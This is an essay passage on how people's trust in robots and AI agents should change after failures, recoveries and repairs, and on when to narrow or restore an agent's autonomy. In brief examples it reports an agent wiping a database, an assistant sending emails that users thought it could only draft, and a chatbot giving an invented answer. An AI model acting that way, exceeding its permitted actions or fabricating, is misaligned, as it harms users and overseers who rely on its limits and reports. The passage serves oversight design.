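A demonstrated correction gives people better grounds for trust than an apology. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) includes sample messages for a robot that has gone to the wrong room. In one, the robot apologises and promises not to repeat the mistake, which gives hospital staff nothing to check. In another, it says that a smudged camera caused the error and that a member of staff has cleaned the lens. Staff can inspect the lens and watch the next deliveries, although by the 3/n rule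 they would need 30 without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 10%. A promise can also backfire. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites research in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had made no response.

### Whether a good recovery can raise trust

The experiments described here give little support to the "service recovery paradox", the claim from customer service research that a well-handled failure leaves people more trusting than if nothing had gone wrong. In the Ulm simulator, the malfunction groups' trust ended slightly higher than the comparison group's in one experiment and slightly lower in the other, and neither difference was significant. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study lowered their ratings of the advisor even after a successful correction. The delivery robot that apologized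 regained its original rating but not the higher one it had reached after a success.

These experiments mostly measured trust in the party that had failed, and people have little reason to trust that party more afterwards. But a recovery can justify more trust in the whole arrangement, meaning the agent and its safeguards together, because it may be the first real evidence that a safeguard works. Suppose a firm believes that its agent has a 0.1% chance of wiping a £10,000 database on any job, and that its untested backup has a 50% chance of working. The expected loss is £5 per job. The agent then wipes the database and the backup restores it. If the firm now puts the chance of another wipe at 0.3% and the chance that the backup works at 90%, the expected loss falls to £3, so the firm should trust the arrangement more even though it should trust the agent less.

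The result depends on how much the firm learns about each part. If the accident suggests that the agent will wipe the database on 1% of jobs, the expected loss rises to £10, even though the firm now has more confidence in the backup. A rehearsal would also have shown that the backup works, without putting the real database at risk.

### Recoveries that hide defects

Recovery can work so smoothly that users stop noticing failures. Suppose an agent fails on 5% of jobs, but an automatic rollback and retry recovers 98% of those. Users see only one failure in 1,000 jobs and may conclude that the agent is excellent. If an update then lowers the recovery rate to 90%, users will see five failures in 1,000 jobs, although the agent itself is no worse than before. They had no way to know how much they depended on the rollback.

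Visible errors can also stop lowering people's trust. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people's trust in a bathing robot fell when it began to make errors, then returned almost to its original level while the errors continued. The participants may have decided that the errors were harmless, and if they were right, their trust was well calibrated. But it would be dangerous to dismiss errors in the same way when they are harmless only because a person, or a system such as Auto-GCAS, usually catches them.

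A firm can guard against this by counting recoveries as well as final failures. Alerting users to every retry would soon annoy them, but whoever decides how much autonomy the agent gets should see the total. In the example, that person would see about 50 failures in every 1,000 jobs instead of one.

### When to agree a new level of control

Not every failure calls for a new agreement. If the parties expected the agent to make one serious error in 1,000 invoices, an error in the first 200 is weak evidence that their estimate was wrong, because there is an 18% chance of at least one even if the estimate is right. Two errors would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of two or more is only about 2%. The firm may still want to pause the agent after the first error until it understands the cause.

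A single event is enough when it contradicts an assumption behind the agreement. If a driver needs twelve seconds to take over and the car allows ten, the level of control depends on a driver who can't take over in time, even if the car happened to stop safely. The same is true when a backup is found to be empty, or when an agent sends emails that everyone thought it could only draft. A near miss of this kind deserves the same response as an accident, although people are likely to take it less seriously because of outcome bias.

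A firm should base its response to a failure on which part failed, because a general loss of trust would not show what to change. A mistake by the agent is a reason to narrow what the agent may do. If a clerk misses a fraud, that is a reason to give the clerk better information or to stop relying on the clerk's check. If the backup fails, the firm should suspend irreversible work until it has a tested replacement.

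Users sometimes make such distinctions themselves. After seeing OpenClaw send an email without a preview, none of the 20 students in *Assistant or Actor?* ruled out using it, though nine would have limited it to low-risk personal tasks. On average, they agreed strongly that they would use it in future with the right safeguards (4.45 out of 5). But if users change how they use a system without telling anyone, other people may keep relying on the old arrangement. In about 15% of responses to a chatbot's invented answer in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), people mentioned changing their future use. A manager who heard none of these responses would not know which checks people had added or dropped.

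Good evidence can also justify more autonomy. After a repair, records from before the fault are a poor guide to the part that changed, so the firm should count that part's successes from zero. The parties can agree in advance how many successes they need before restoring autonomy, because people left to judge for themselves may wait too long, as Desai's participants did when their robot became reliable again. This rule would also prevent the agent from regaining authority through a persuasive apology before anyone has tested the repair.
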